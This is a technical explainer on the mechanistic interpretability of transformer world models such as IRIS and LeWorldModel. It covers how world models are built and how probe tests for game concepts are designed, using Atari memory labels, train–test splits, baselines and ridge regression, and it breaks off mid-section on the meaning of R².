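# Mechanistic interpretability of transformer world models for games and robotics

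## What a transformer world model is

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. The environment can be an Atari game, a 3D combat game, or a table with a robot arm over it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes internally. Researchers who apply it to world models ask, for example, whether a network that generates the next frame of *Pong* has internal numbers that correspond to the ball's position, and whether the generated frame depends on those numbers.

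Many recent world models use transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, to make predictions. The idea of a world model is older than the transformer. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) point to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an extra module predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. The modern form of the term comes from David Ha and Schmidhuber, whose 2018 paper, also titled *World Models*, divided an agent into a large network that learns to model the environment without supervision and a small controller that learns its task using the large network.

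### Encoder, transition and outputs

A world model needs an encoder and a transition model. The encoder turns the observation $o_t$ at time $t$, typically a video frame, into a more compact description $z_t$. The transition model takes that description, often along with a few earlier ones, plus the actions, and predicts the description of the next frame:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_{\le t},\, a_{\le t})$$

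The hat marks a prediction. The other parts of the model are optional: a decoder that turns $\hat z_{t+1}$ back into an image, an output for the reward, and an output for whether the episode (one game or one attempt) ends. Zidan and colleagues combine all of these in a single distribution, $p(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $r_t$ is the reward and $s_t$ is a latent state, a summary of the past information that helps predict the future. One frame is often not enough for this summary. A still from *Pong* shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the model has to use earlier frames.

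Which options a designer includes depends on what the model is for. A reward output ties the model to one task, so *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) leaves it out. *DINO-WM* does include a decoder so that people can look at the predictions, but trains it separately from the predictor. Performance got worse when the decoder's error was also used to train the predictor.

To predict more than one step ahead, a program feeds the model's prediction back in as though it were an observation, adds another action, and repeats. The resulting chain of predictions is called a rollout, and researchers often call the process "imagination". Errors accumulate because each prediction builds on the errors in the previous one.

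People put up with those errors because real experience is slow or expensive to collect. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) reports that the earlier agent DreamerV2 took months of gameplay to learn Atari games, and that OpenAI Five took thousands of years to learn *Dota 2*. Engineers can speed up some games, but they generally can't speed up a robot, and a robot's mistakes cost money. An agent can instead train inside rollouts, collecting as much simulated experience as the computing budget allows, and then act without the world model. Or it can plan by testing many action sequences in the model before each real move and choosing the best one.

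### The parts of a transformer

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and may be part of a frame or an action in a world model. The network converts each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and then updates these vectors in a series of layers. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Nearly every experiment on the inside of a world model consists of reading hidden states, changing them, or both.

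Each layer does two jobs. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. For position $i$, an attention head computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for every position $j$ it may draw on, then adds up transformed copies of the vectors there in proportion to the weights:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$ and $W$ is a learned matrix. The attention weights depend on the hidden states, so a head could, for example, fetch information about one region of the screen from the previous frame. Each layer runs several heads in parallel. The restriction $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which prevents a position from using information from later ones. Without it, the network could copy the answer during training. A small feed-forward network, or MLP, does the second job, processing each position separately.

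Neither step overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its result to what was already there:

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}(\text{norm}(h)), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(h))$$

The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, so an experimenter can add a vector to the stream midway through the network and observe how it affects the remaining layers.

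### IRIS: predicting codes

IRIS, an Atari agent by Micheli and colleagues, contains a token world model, which turns each frame into discrete codes and uses a transformer to predict the next codes.

The encoder is a convolutional network, a standard type for images. It takes a 64×64 colour frame and puts out 16 vectors $y_t^1, \dots, y_t^{16}$. A codebook holds 512 learned vectors $e_1, \dots, e_{512}$, and the encoder replaces each of the 16 with the index of its nearest neighbour in the book:

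$$z_t^k = \arg\min_i \lVert y_t^k - e_i \rVert$$

The frame is now 16 integers between 1 and 512, which take up 144 bits, compared with about 98,000 for the raw pixels. A decoder reconstructs the frame from these integers. The encoder and decoder learn together from frames of past play, mostly by reducing the difference between the original and reconstructed frames. Feeding pixels directly to the transformer would be impractical because the computation required for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, and a single frame has 4,096 pixels.

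The transformer receives up to 20 time steps, or 340 tokens, with each step made of a frame's 16 codes followed by one action token. It has 10 layers with 4 attention heads each, and every hidden state has 256 numbers. The network predicts the next frame's codes one at a time, each conditional on the codes already chosen for that frame. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode ends. For each code, it outputs a probability for every entry in the codebook. The program samples from these probabilities, so the same start can lead to different futures. In *KungFuMaster*, four rollouts from one frame that contained only the player produced different types and numbers of opponents.

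The agent's policy, the network that chooses actions, trains only in such rollouts. Each rollout starts from a real frame from the agent's past play. The decoder reconstructs the frame, the policy chooses an action based on the reconstruction, and the transformer predicts what follows. This repeats for 20 steps or until the model predicts the end of the episode. The policy is a separate network that takes only decoded frames as input. Micheli and colleagues suggest that it could probably use the transformer's internal representations, but in IRIS it doesn't. Even if a hidden state encodes the ball's position perfectly, that information can help the policy only through the decoded frames and the model's predictions of rewards and episode endings.

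IRIS simulates some games well. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 actions per game, about two hours of play. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, IRIS averaged 1.046 over 26 games and beat the human score in 10 of them. The median was only 0.289, so a few high-scoring games raised the average. In *Pong*, IRIS reproduced the ball, the players and the scoreboard pixel for pixel when given the first two frames of a real sequence and the true actions after that.

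In *Alien*, by contrast, 16 codes per frame were too few, and the autoencoder (encoder and decoder together) often erased the player, switched colours and misplaced rewards. With 64 codes, it redrew the scene properly. In another game, *BankHeist*, the same increase raised the agent's score from 53 to 283. Before looking for a concept inside the transformer, it is worth checking that the encoder preserves it. If the encoder discards it, no analysis will find it in the transformer unless other frames or the actions supply the missing information.

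The decoder can also take over part of the game's dynamics from the transformer. In *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization*, Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2024) describe their later model, Δ-IRIS, whose encoder and decoder draw on past frames and actions, so that four codes are enough to describe what has changed. They replaced the transformer's predicted codes with random ones in Crafter, a simplified relative of *Minecraft*. The layout, the player's movement and the crafting of items still came out right, but cows appeared and disappeared. Because the decoder in Δ-IRIS handles the predictable part of the dynamics, a search confined to the transformer could miss it.

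### LeWorldModel: predicting embeddings

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent world model, whose transition predicts the embedding of the next frame, a single vector of 192 numbers, rather than codes or pixels. Training does not require the model to reconstruct the frame. The design belongs to a family that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

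The encoder is a vision transformer, which treats square patches of an image as tokens. It cuts a 224×224 frame into 256 patches and runs them through 12 layers, together with one extra token that summarizes the whole frame. A small projection turns the extra token's final state into the embedding $z_t$.

The predictor is a second transformer, with six layers and 16 attention heads. It takes the embeddings of up to three recent frames. Actions enter at every layer through adaptive layer normalisation, which uses them to set how far the network rescales and shifts its activations. In IRIS, by contrast, actions take up their own positions in the sequence. The rescaling and shifting adjustments start at zero, so the influence of the action grows gradually during training.

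Both parts, about 15 million parameters in all, learn together from recorded frames and actions. The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

With the first term alone, the encoder could map every frame to the same vector, making the next embedding trivial to predict but useless. This is called collapse. The second term prevents it by projecting a batch of embeddings $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and penalising any departure from a normal distribution along each, so identical embeddings incur a large penalty. Training uses no rewards, labels or frame reconstruction, so any physical information in the embedding is there because it helped to predict the next embedding or because the second term pushed different frames apart.

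Planning starts from two pictures, the current frame and a frame that shows the goal. In the task Push-T, for instance, an agent has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The encoder embeds both pictures, and the planner looks for actions $a_1, \dots, a_H$ whose rollout ends near the goal's embedding $z_g$, that is, with a low cost

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

The program searches for a plan with the cross-entropy method. It samples 300 random action sequences, rolls each one out in the model, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, centres the next round of sampling on those, and repeats, up to 30 times in Push-T. A plan covers five predictor steps, each spanning five environment steps. The agent carries out the plan, encodes the new frame and plans again. The full planning process takes less than a second, 48 times faster than with DINO-WM. It assumes that two frames with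 nearby embeddings show physically similar situations, which the loss does not enforce.

### Other transformers, and two models without one

DINO-WM also plans toward a goal picture, but it uses a frozen encoder, DINOv2, which was pretrained on a large and varied collection of images. A transformer learns to predict the features of every patch in the next frame at once, whereas IRIS predicts one code at a time. V-JEPA 2-AC, introduced in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), likewise puts an action-conditioned predictor on top of a frozen video encoder. The predictor learns from data collected while people remotely controlled a table-top Franka robot arm. Planning with it takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with roughly four minutes for planning with generated pixels, according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). *RoboJEPA* (2026) follows a similar approach with a much larger mixture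 of robot data. A frozen encoder complicates interpretation because a concept found in its embeddings may not have been learned during world-model training.

STORM combines a transformer with the random latent variables of a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution and samples from it. *STORM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a mean of 126.7% of human performance on Atari 100k. Microsoft's WHAM applies the IRIS recipe on a far larger scale. *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues) describes a transformer with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on more than seven years of human play of the combat game *Bleeding Edge*, with 540 codes per frame. It predicts both the next picture and the player's next controller action, but takes minutes to generate a few frames. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World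 Models* (Stevenson, Bignell and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, WHAM-RT, which reaches 17 frames per second by drafting all the codes of a frame in one pass and using a smaller transformer to correct them.

DreamerV3 and DIAMOND serve as comparisons because they predict without a transformer. DreamerV3, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), is recurrent, so it updates a running state at each step, whereas a transformer can look back at each earlier position directly. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that this state has a deterministic part and a random part made of discrete variables. DIAMOND uses diffusion, which produces a frame by starting from noise and removing it in steps. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) argues for diffusion on the grounds that compact discrete codes may lose visual details that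 matter for play, much as happened to IRIS in *Alien*. *RolloutFaith* (2026) compares internal edits across all three families, with STORM as the transformer.

### Two meanings of "world model"

All of these networks were trained to simulate an environment. Interpretability researchers also use "world model" to mean an internal representation of a game that emerges in a network without anyone building it in. A transcript model is a transformer trained only to predict the next move in written game records. The best-known one, Othello-GPT, receives only lists of moves, so researchers say it has a world model if its hidden states encode the position on the board.

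In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say that a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a weighted sum, maps its internal state to a simplified description of the true situation. A simulator need not meet this definition, as they note about the kind that Ha and Schmidhuber built. Simulators are called world models because they simulate an environment, whereas the term refers to what a transcript model represents internally.

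Results about transcript models don't automatically hold for simulators, or the reverse. Othello-GPT has to reconstruct the board from the whole move list, since no single token shows it, whereas every frame IRIS receives shows the paddle. Finding the paddle's position in IRIS's hidden states may therefore show only that the model kept information from its input. To guard against this, Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if the same kind of simple function also cannot read the variable directly from the input.

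To do well in training, Othello-GPT also needs only the information that bears on the next move, while IRIS has to account for the whole frame, including the scenery. Othello-GPT predicts the moves themselves, whereas a world model receives an action from outside and has to predict its consequences. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions out of their definition. A clear internal representation of an Othello board is therefore weak evidence about how a robot's world model predicts the effects of a push.

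In either case, how well a network predicts doesn't settle what is inside it. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could give every next position in tic-tac-toe without containing anything we would call a model of the game. A network can also make mistakes despite containing an accurate model. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) re-examined a transformer that had learned from random walks through the streets of Manhattan. An earlier team had reconstructed a street map from the network's outputs, got a tangle, and concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real map. Beckmann and his co-authors found a faithful map of intersections and streets inside the network, and found that its wrong turns came mostly from losing track of its position on that map. Similarly, flawless *Pong* output doesn't show whether a network represents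 the ball's position, in what form, or whether its predictions use that information.

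## How a test of game and environment concepts is built

To test whether a network represents a ball's position, researchers usually collect thousands of frames of play, label each with the ball's true position, and pair the labels with the hidden states that the frozen model computes for the same frames. They then train a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from the hidden state, and measure how accurate its predictions are. Most mistakes happen while preparing the data, and they are easy to miss because a badly built test still produces a plausible score.

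### Defining a concept

A concept is a named variable that a program can compute from the environment's true state. If $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, a concept is a function of it:

$$c_t = f(s_t)$$

Many of the examples below come from *Breakout*. According to the Farama Foundation's Atari documentation, the player has five lives and moves a paddle to hit a ball into a wall of bricks. The state includes the positions of the ball and paddle, the ball's direction, and which bricks remain. Writing $f$ as code requires decisions that a name like "ball position" leaves open, such as what the value should be after a lost life, when there is no ball.

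The model receives frames and actions, not the state $s_t$, so how hard a concept is to infer depends on how much of it those inputs show. The easiest concepts, such as the paddle's position, are visible in a single frame, and the network may simply have kept them from its input.

Estimating velocity requires at least two frames. If the ball's horizontal position is $x_t$, its average horizontal velocity over $k$ frames is $(x_t - x_{t-k})/k$. If a probe can read velocity from a transformer's hidden state but not from the encoding of the latest frame, the transformer has probably combined information across time. Whether the transformer needs to do this depends on the model as well as the game, since an encoder that takes a stack of four frames already has the motion in its input.

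Other concepts are hidden from view. In *SCRATCHWORLD*, Lin (2026) describes a fruit-catching game, written in the block-based programming environment Scratch, whose score never appears on the screen. A model can determine the score only by counting catches. Researchers can also hide information that is normally visible. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, Meng (2023) masked frames from 20 Atari games with an adjustable probability and tested whether a linear classifier could still recover the game's variables.

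Relational concepts, such as a threat or a blocked path, depend on several things at once and need to be chosen carefully. The horizontal gap between ball and paddle is a weaker choice because it is just $x_{\text{ball}} - x_{\text{paddle}}$, so any linear probe that can recover both positions can also recover the gap. "A brick lies in the ball's path" is a better choice because no weighted sum of positions determines whether it is true.

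The last kind is counterfactual: what would follow an action, whether or not the player took it. If $T$ is the environment's own transition rule, the concept is

$$c_t^{a} = f(T(s_t, a))$$

In Lin's game, the right arrow moves a basket 40 units, but the edge of the stage stops it at 240. If the basket starts at 208, the correct next position is 240, but a model that has learned only the key's usual effect would predict 248. Away from the edge, that model would be correct, so a test made up of typical moments could not show whether a model had learned the effect of the edge.

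### Labels from game memory

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, and the emulator that researchers use exposes all of them at every time step. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, worked out what many of these bytes mean by consulting commented disassemblies of the games' code. They verified 308 variables across 22 games and wrote a wrapper that returns their values as labels with each frame. *Breakout* has 35 variables, including the paddle's position, the ball's two coordinates, the score, and whether particular bricks still exist.

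A byte doesn't always match what appears on screen. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, point out that games add offsets when they draw objects and sometimes pack several facts into one byte. A linear probe can learn to add a constant offset, but packed bytes are a problem. According to OCAtari's *RAM extraction mode* documentation, *Breakout* uses individual bits to decide which objects to display. A brick's label is therefore one bit, and treating the whole byte as a number produces a variable that means very little.

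Delfosse and colleagues wrote software that converts the bytes into a list of objects with positions and sizes. To work out the conversion, they located objects in the picture by colour and looked for bytes that correlated with their positions. They could also change a byte and watch what moved. This is the stronger check because a byte can correlate with the ball's position without controlling it.

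They then compared the objects found in memory with those found by colour, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of objects found in memory that colour detection also found) and recall (the share of objects found by colour that were also found in memory). With a trained agent playing, F1 was 99.7 out of 100 on *Breakout*, 83.6 on *Ms. Pac-Man* and 64.1 on *Gopher*. Memory still includes a ghost that has blinked off the screen and objects that vanish for a few frames after the player dies, while colour detection misses blinking and overlapping objects. The correct label depends on whether the concept is the ghost's position or only its visible position.

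Low resolution can also make a probe less accurate. Anand and colleagues warn in the instructions for their code that the labels are meant for full frames of 210×160 pixels and that probing won't be accurate on smaller ones. IRIS takes 64×64 frames, so each of its pixels covers an area about 2.5 pixels wide and 3.3 high in the original, and the shrinking alone could cause some of the error in a ball probe. One way to estimate how much is to train a network directly on the small frames to predict the label, and treat its score as an approximate ceiling. Anand and colleagues trained a supervised network of this kind on full-size frames, and it reached an F1 of 0.94 out of 1 in *Breakout*.

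### Labels from simulators, game engines and tiles

A physics simulator stores positions, velocities and joint angles as numbers, so labels for a robot arm can come directly from the simulator's state. Errors in these labels usually come from conventions. For example, 359° and 1° are only 2° apart, but squared error treats them as far apart, so it is better to predict the angle's sine and cosine. The simulator may also run several physics steps between frames, and each label has to come from the same moment as its frame. The state also includes quantities that no single frame reveals, such as mass and friction. If a probe can't find these, the cause is not necessarily the model, because the recorded motion may not have revealed them either.

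For board games, a rules engine replays the moves and computes the owner of every square exactly. The result can still be off by one move, for instance if the board is recorded before the latest discs have flipped, or it can describe the board in different terms from those the network uses.

Crafter's world is a grid of tiles, such as grass, stone and water, which makes it easy to label square by square. *RolloutFaith* gives each tile in a 7×9 window one of 19 labels, based on the picture. Labels from the game's internal map would be more exact, but they could include things the picture doesn't show, such as the ground under a cow. With either kind of label, a model can score well just by getting common terrain like grass right, so *RolloutFaith* weights its accuracy by tile class.

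### Labels from detectors, and why *RolloutFaith* dropped *Breakout*

A frame generated by a world model has no game memory behind it, so researchers have to use a detector to identify what it shows. For recorded play of *Street Fighter 3*, *StatePlay* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took the timer, health points and skill meters from emulator memory. For generated clips, it used image trackers to follow the characters, a classifier trained on about 5,000 clips to recognise attacks, and two general AI models, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5, to judge whether the clips followed the game's rules. A detector that works on real frames can fail on generated ones, where objects may be blurred or missing.

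*RolloutFaith* edits hidden states and checks the frames that follow. It originally included *Breakout*, where it measured the ball's location. The researchers ran DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM on the same 86 events from 47 episodes and applied a ball detector to the eight frames after each event. The detector found the ball in 86.4% of DIAMOND's frames, 5.1% of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's.

These figures don't show whether the models failed to draw a ball or drew one that the detector didn't recognise. The STORM model also came from an interrupted training run. *RolloutFaith* attributes the exclusion to inadequate prediction and measurement together, and doesn't claim that the architectures can't handle the game. Labelling a few hundred of the generated frames by hand would have shown how much each contributed.

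The researchers replaced *Breakout* with the platform game CoinRun after confirming on 16 development levels that they could measure terrain in all three models' output. This allowed a fair comparison, but terrain covers a lot of the screen, so the benchmark no longer tested a small, fast object. *Breakout* remains usable when the frames are real. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND for the ball's two coordinates, the paddle's position and the score, using labels from emulator memory.

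### Labels for actions nobody took

A counterfactual label requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. The researcher saves the state, runs the simulator with one action, restores the state, and runs it again with another. Both runs need the same random numbers, or the difference between them will partly reflect chance. Lin obtains every label in SCRATCHWORLD by replay, with sources of randomness such as clock readings held fixed. The pipeline then repeats each replay in a fresh process and discards any label that comes out differently. Lin used the benchmark's 892 items to test language models through prompts, but the same labels could be used to probe hidden states.

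Interphyre could supply similar pairs for physics. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) introduces it as a set of two-dimensional puzzles that a program generates from seeds, which fix the geometry and starting conditions. It extends an older benchmark, PHYRE, with tools for inspecting a scene, simulating it, intervening in it and observing the intermediate motion. Chandra and colleagues built it to test whether language-model agents can learn by experiment. An interpretability researcher could simulate a seed, reload it, move one object, simulate it again, and give both versions to a world model. Any difference in the hidden states would then come from that one change.

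Some scenes would make poor pairs. In a level with a catapult, one agent found that changing the drop height by 0.25 moved the landing point by 1.5 to 2 units, and that in some zones the landing point varied unpredictably. Even a good model might mispredict the effect of a small change in those zones, so it would make sense to score them separately.

### Choosing concepts and gathering play

Researchers should choose the list of concepts before they see any probe results. With 35 variables and 10 layers, there are 350 scores, and some will be high by luck. Researchers can drop a concept if the reason comes from the labels alone. For example, Anand and colleagues removed variables with an entropy below 0.6. These variables nearly always took the same value, so a constant guess would have predicted them well.

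The next step is to record play that covers the situations the concepts are about. In *Breakout*, a script has to press FIRE to serve the ball, as the Farama Foundation's general Atari documentation explains, or it will record a game in which nothing happens. A random player rarely gets far, so its recordings will contain few broken walls. A skilled player keeps the paddle under the ball, so their horizontal positions are correlated, and a probe that seems to find the ball can actually be using the paddle's position.

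Using data from both random and trained agents helps with both problems. Anand and colleagues collected one dataset from random play and another from a trained agent that took a random action 20% of the time. Delfosse and colleagues took 30% of their games from a random agent and 70% from a trained one, and started some games partway through by editing the memory.

Rare events may need oversampling. In *StatePlay*, wins, losses, successful special moves and failed ones each make up 10% of the 10,000 training clips. An average over such a set does not describe ordinary play, so it helps to report each category separately.

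### Recording hidden states

The researcher then runs the frozen model on the recorded play and saves its hidden states by layer, position and time step. For IRIS, the hidden states of one full sequence come to 870,400 numbers. Keeping only a few positions reduces the amount of data, but the choice of positions affects the result. Because of the causal mask, the hidden state at the first of a frame's 16 codes contains no information from the other 15. A probe at that position may miss the ball only because the transformer hasn't yet processed the part of the frame that shows it. The action token comes last in each step, so its hidden state can draw on the whole frame.

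What the test measures also depends on the time step the label comes from. Matching the hidden state at the action token with the ball's current position tests what the model has retained, while matching it with the next position tests what the model predicts.

World models differ so much in structure that researchers have tended to rewrite this recording code for each one. WorldModelLens, which Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, released in June 2026, is an attempt at a shared tool. To connect a model, a programmer writes an adapter with four required methods:

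- `encode` turns an observation into a latent description.
- `transition` advances the state, with or without an action.
- `initial_state` supplies a starting point.
- `sample_z` draws a sample when the latent description is random.

Five more methods are optional: decoding a picture, predicting the reward, predicting whether the episode continues, choosing an action, and estimating how good a state is. Each adapter declares which of these its model has, and an analysis skips whatever is missing.

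The software attaches hooks to the model's components. A hook is a point where a program can read or overwrite a hidden state. Each hook has a name and a time index, so a researcher can read a component's output at step 5 only. One command runs the model and stores every hooked state under its name and time index. Another replaces chosen values during a run, as activation patching requires. The software can also produce an imagined rollout by continuing from a chosen state without further observations. It can replay a recorded trajectory with an edit to show how the model's later predictions change. Unused hooks make each step about 12% slower, and storing every hooked state makes it 6.7 times slower.

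Challagundla and colleagues list adapters for nine model families, including IRIS and DreamerV3, but demonstrate the full analysis only on I-JEPA. I-JEPA learns from still images by predicting the embeddings of masked regions, and it takes no actions. The case study compared the image patches the model attended to with those that most affected its prediction, and found little agreement in three of four layers. It didn't probe a game concept, and testing on a still-image model can't establish whether the rollout and replay functions work well on a game. Some adapters also reimplement an architecture instead of loading its published weights, so their results wouldn't apply to the original trained model. WorldModelLens is a promising design, but it still needs testing on models that predict the effects of actions.

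### Splitting the data

Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical. Randomly splitting frames between training and test sets may put frame 500 in one and frame 501 in the other, so the probe can score well on the test by memorizing similar frames. Keeping each episode entirely in one set prevents this. Zhang used five-fold cross-validation on 10,000 frames per game, which means training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest, repeated so that each fifth is the test set once. Zhang doesn't state whether the folds kept episodes whole, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

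Even separate episodes can share frames. For example, every game of *Breakout* begins with the same wall. Anand and colleagues also made sure that no frame appeared in both the training and test sets. In games that generate their own levels, it is natural to split the data by level. *RolloutFaith* trained its CoinRun world models on levels 0 to 199, fitted its editing methods on eight other levels, validated them on another eight, and drew its test from 48 new ones.

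### Baselines and the metric

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In Zhang's *Breakout* data, a linear probe on raw pixels recovered the paddle's position and the game score with an R² above 0.99, so finding them in IRIS is almost no evidence of what the transformer does. The game score is probably so easy to recover because it depends on which bricks are gone, and those are visible. For the ball's horizontal position, the pixel probe's R² was −1.31, much worse than guessing the mean. That baseline is easy to beat, and the pixel probe may have overfitted, because a 64×64 colour frame has 12,288 values, more than the 8,000 frames in four of the five folds.

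An untrained network is often a harder baseline to beat than always guessing the most common value. On *Breakout*, Anand and colleagues got an F1 of 0.51 with a convolutional network with random weights, compared with 0.17 for guessing the most common value and 0.88 for their own trained method. The random network's hidden states still contain information from the picture, and a probe can recover some of it. Control tasks, which use random or shuffled labels, show how much the probe can learn by itself.

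Tests of predictions about the future should include a baseline that copies the present state. In one example from Lin's fruit-catching game, a key press changes 6 of the 496 variables in the state, so copying the old state gets 98.8% of them right. Across SCRATCHWORLD's long synthetic sequences, copying got 91.4% of variables right. Lin's main metric therefore gives credit only for naming a variable that changed and computing its new value, so copying scores zero whenever something changes.

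Researchers should fix the metric in advance too. For a continuous concept, this is usually

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (c_t - \hat c_t)^2}{\sum_t (c_t - \bar c)^2}$$

where $\hat c_t$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the mean. R² depends on how much the concept varies in the data. Suppose a probe is typically off by 4 pixels. If the ball's position has a standard deviation of 40 pixels, R² is $1 - 16/1600 = 0.99$. If the ball stays in a narrow channel with a standard deviation of 8, the same error gives $1 - 16/64 = 0.75$. Reporting the error in pixels as well avoids mistaking a difference between datasets for a difference between models.

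### Counting episodes

Ten thousand frames are not ten thousand independent observations. A standard approximation from survey statistics gives the effective sample size for $n$ frames in episodes of $m$ frames each, where $\rho$ is the correlation between frames from the same episode:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 20 episodes of 500 frames and a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same episode, 10,000 frames carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. Treating the episode as the unit is simpler and safer. *RolloutFaith* has 687 test predictions per model and method, from only 133 episodes and levels. It averages within each episode or level, then weights these averages equally. For its confidence intervals, it resamples whole episodes or levels with replacement 10,000 times and measures how much the overall average varies.

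### A suite for *Breakout*

The table below applies these steps to a token world model such as IRIS. Zhang's four variables are all visible in a single frame, and this suite adds concepts that a model can't copy from its latest input.

| Concept | Label source | Difficulty | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle position | Memory | Visible in one frame | Linear probe on raw pixels |
| Score | Memory | Visible in one frame | Linear probe on raw pixels |
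| Whether a given brick remains | One bit in memory | Visible in one frame | Guess based on the score alone |
| Ball position | Memory, leaving out frames with no ball | Visible in one frame, but small | Same probe on an untrained copy of the model |
| Ball velocity | Change in position between frames | Needs several frames | Same probe on the latest frame's codes |
| Position of a masked ball | Memory | Hidden from view | Straight line from the last two visible positions |
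| Whether a brick lies in the ball's path | Computed from ball position, velocity and bricks | Relational | Guess based on ball position and velocity, ignoring the bricks |
| Paddle position after moving right | Emulator rerun from a saved state | Counterfactual | Present position plus the usual step |

Probing for the paddle and the score is mainly a way to check that the test setup works. If a probe can't find the paddle, the labels are probably out of step with the frames. The brick probes need a baseline because a high score means that many bricks are gone, so a probe could use the score to guess fairly well whether a particular brick is gone, without any information about that brick.

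The masked-ball test is the hardest to set up. While the ball flies straight, extending its last known path gives nearly the right answer, so the informative cases are those where it bounces behind the mask. The mask may also disturb the model. Meng could mask frames during training as well as testing, but IRIS learned from complete frames, so it might respond to a covered ball as if a life had been lost. Placing the same mask over an empty part of the screen would show how much of the effect comes from the mask itself.

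The useful frames for testing the counterfactual concept have the paddle close to the right wall, where adding the usual step gives the wrong answer. These frames will be scarce in ordinary play, so the recordings need extra episodes that start with the paddle on that side.

A reasonable plan would be to record 200 games from a mixture of players, train the probes on 120, choose the layer and probe settings on another 40, and use the last 40 only once, to compute the final scores. The reported sample size would then be 40 games, regardless of how many frames they contain.

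## Reading game variables from hidden states

A concept is decodable from a hidden state if a probe can predict the concept's value on frames outside the probe's training set. Decodability depends on the recordings and on the kind of probe, since a weighted sum may fail where a small neural network succeeds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, treats a probe's score as depending jointly on the probe, the model and the data used to train each.

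Researchers restrict probes to simple calculations to test whether a network has put information about the game into a form that is easy to read. No layer can add information that was missing from the model's inputs, so a probe that could perform any calculation would locate the ball at least as well from the raw frames as from the hidden states.

### Three kinds of probe

For a continuous concept, such as the ball's horizontal position, the usual choice is ridge regression. The probe predicts the concept for frame $i$ as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state $h_i$:

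$$\hat c_i = w \cdot h_i + b$$

Training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (c_i - \hat c_i)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$ the method is ordinary least squares. After subtracting the averages from hidden states and labels, the solution is

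$$w = (H^\top H + \alpha I)^{-1} H^\top c$$

where each row of $H$ is one frame's hidden state and $c$ lists the labels.

The penalty shrinks the probe's weights most in directions where the hidden states vary least. If the squared variation along a principal direction of $H$ sums to $s$, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight in that direction by $s/(s+\alpha)$. The weight barely changes when $s$ is much larger than $\alpha$, but shrinks towards zero when $s$ is much smaller, so the probe can miss a concept stored in that direction. This can distort comparisons between models. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports that probes read object positions from an untrained vision transformer with a mean R² of 0.33 under a fixed penalty, and 0.66 when cross-validation chose the penalty.

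For a concept with separate categories, such as whether a brick remains, the probe gives each category $k$ its own weights and turns the results into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(a_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

Training raises the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct category. Anand and colleagues used this kind of probe for positions too, with 256 categories, one for each value that a byte of game memory can take, so a near miss counts the same as any other error. But a classifier can recover a variable from some arrangements of hidden states where ridge regression can't. If the hidden states for a joint's angle lie on a circle, each angle can have its own $a_k$, but no single weighted sum recovers the angle.

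A small neural network, or MLP, puts a hidden layer between the two:

$$\hat c = w_2 \cdot g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe combine its inputs in ways a weighted sum can't, but it also makes it easier for the probe to compute the concept rather than read it from the hidden state.

### What an R² of 0.85 means

R² is easier to picture when converted into a typical error, as a share of the variable's standard deviation:

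$$\frac{\text{typical error}}{\text{standard deviation}} = \sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

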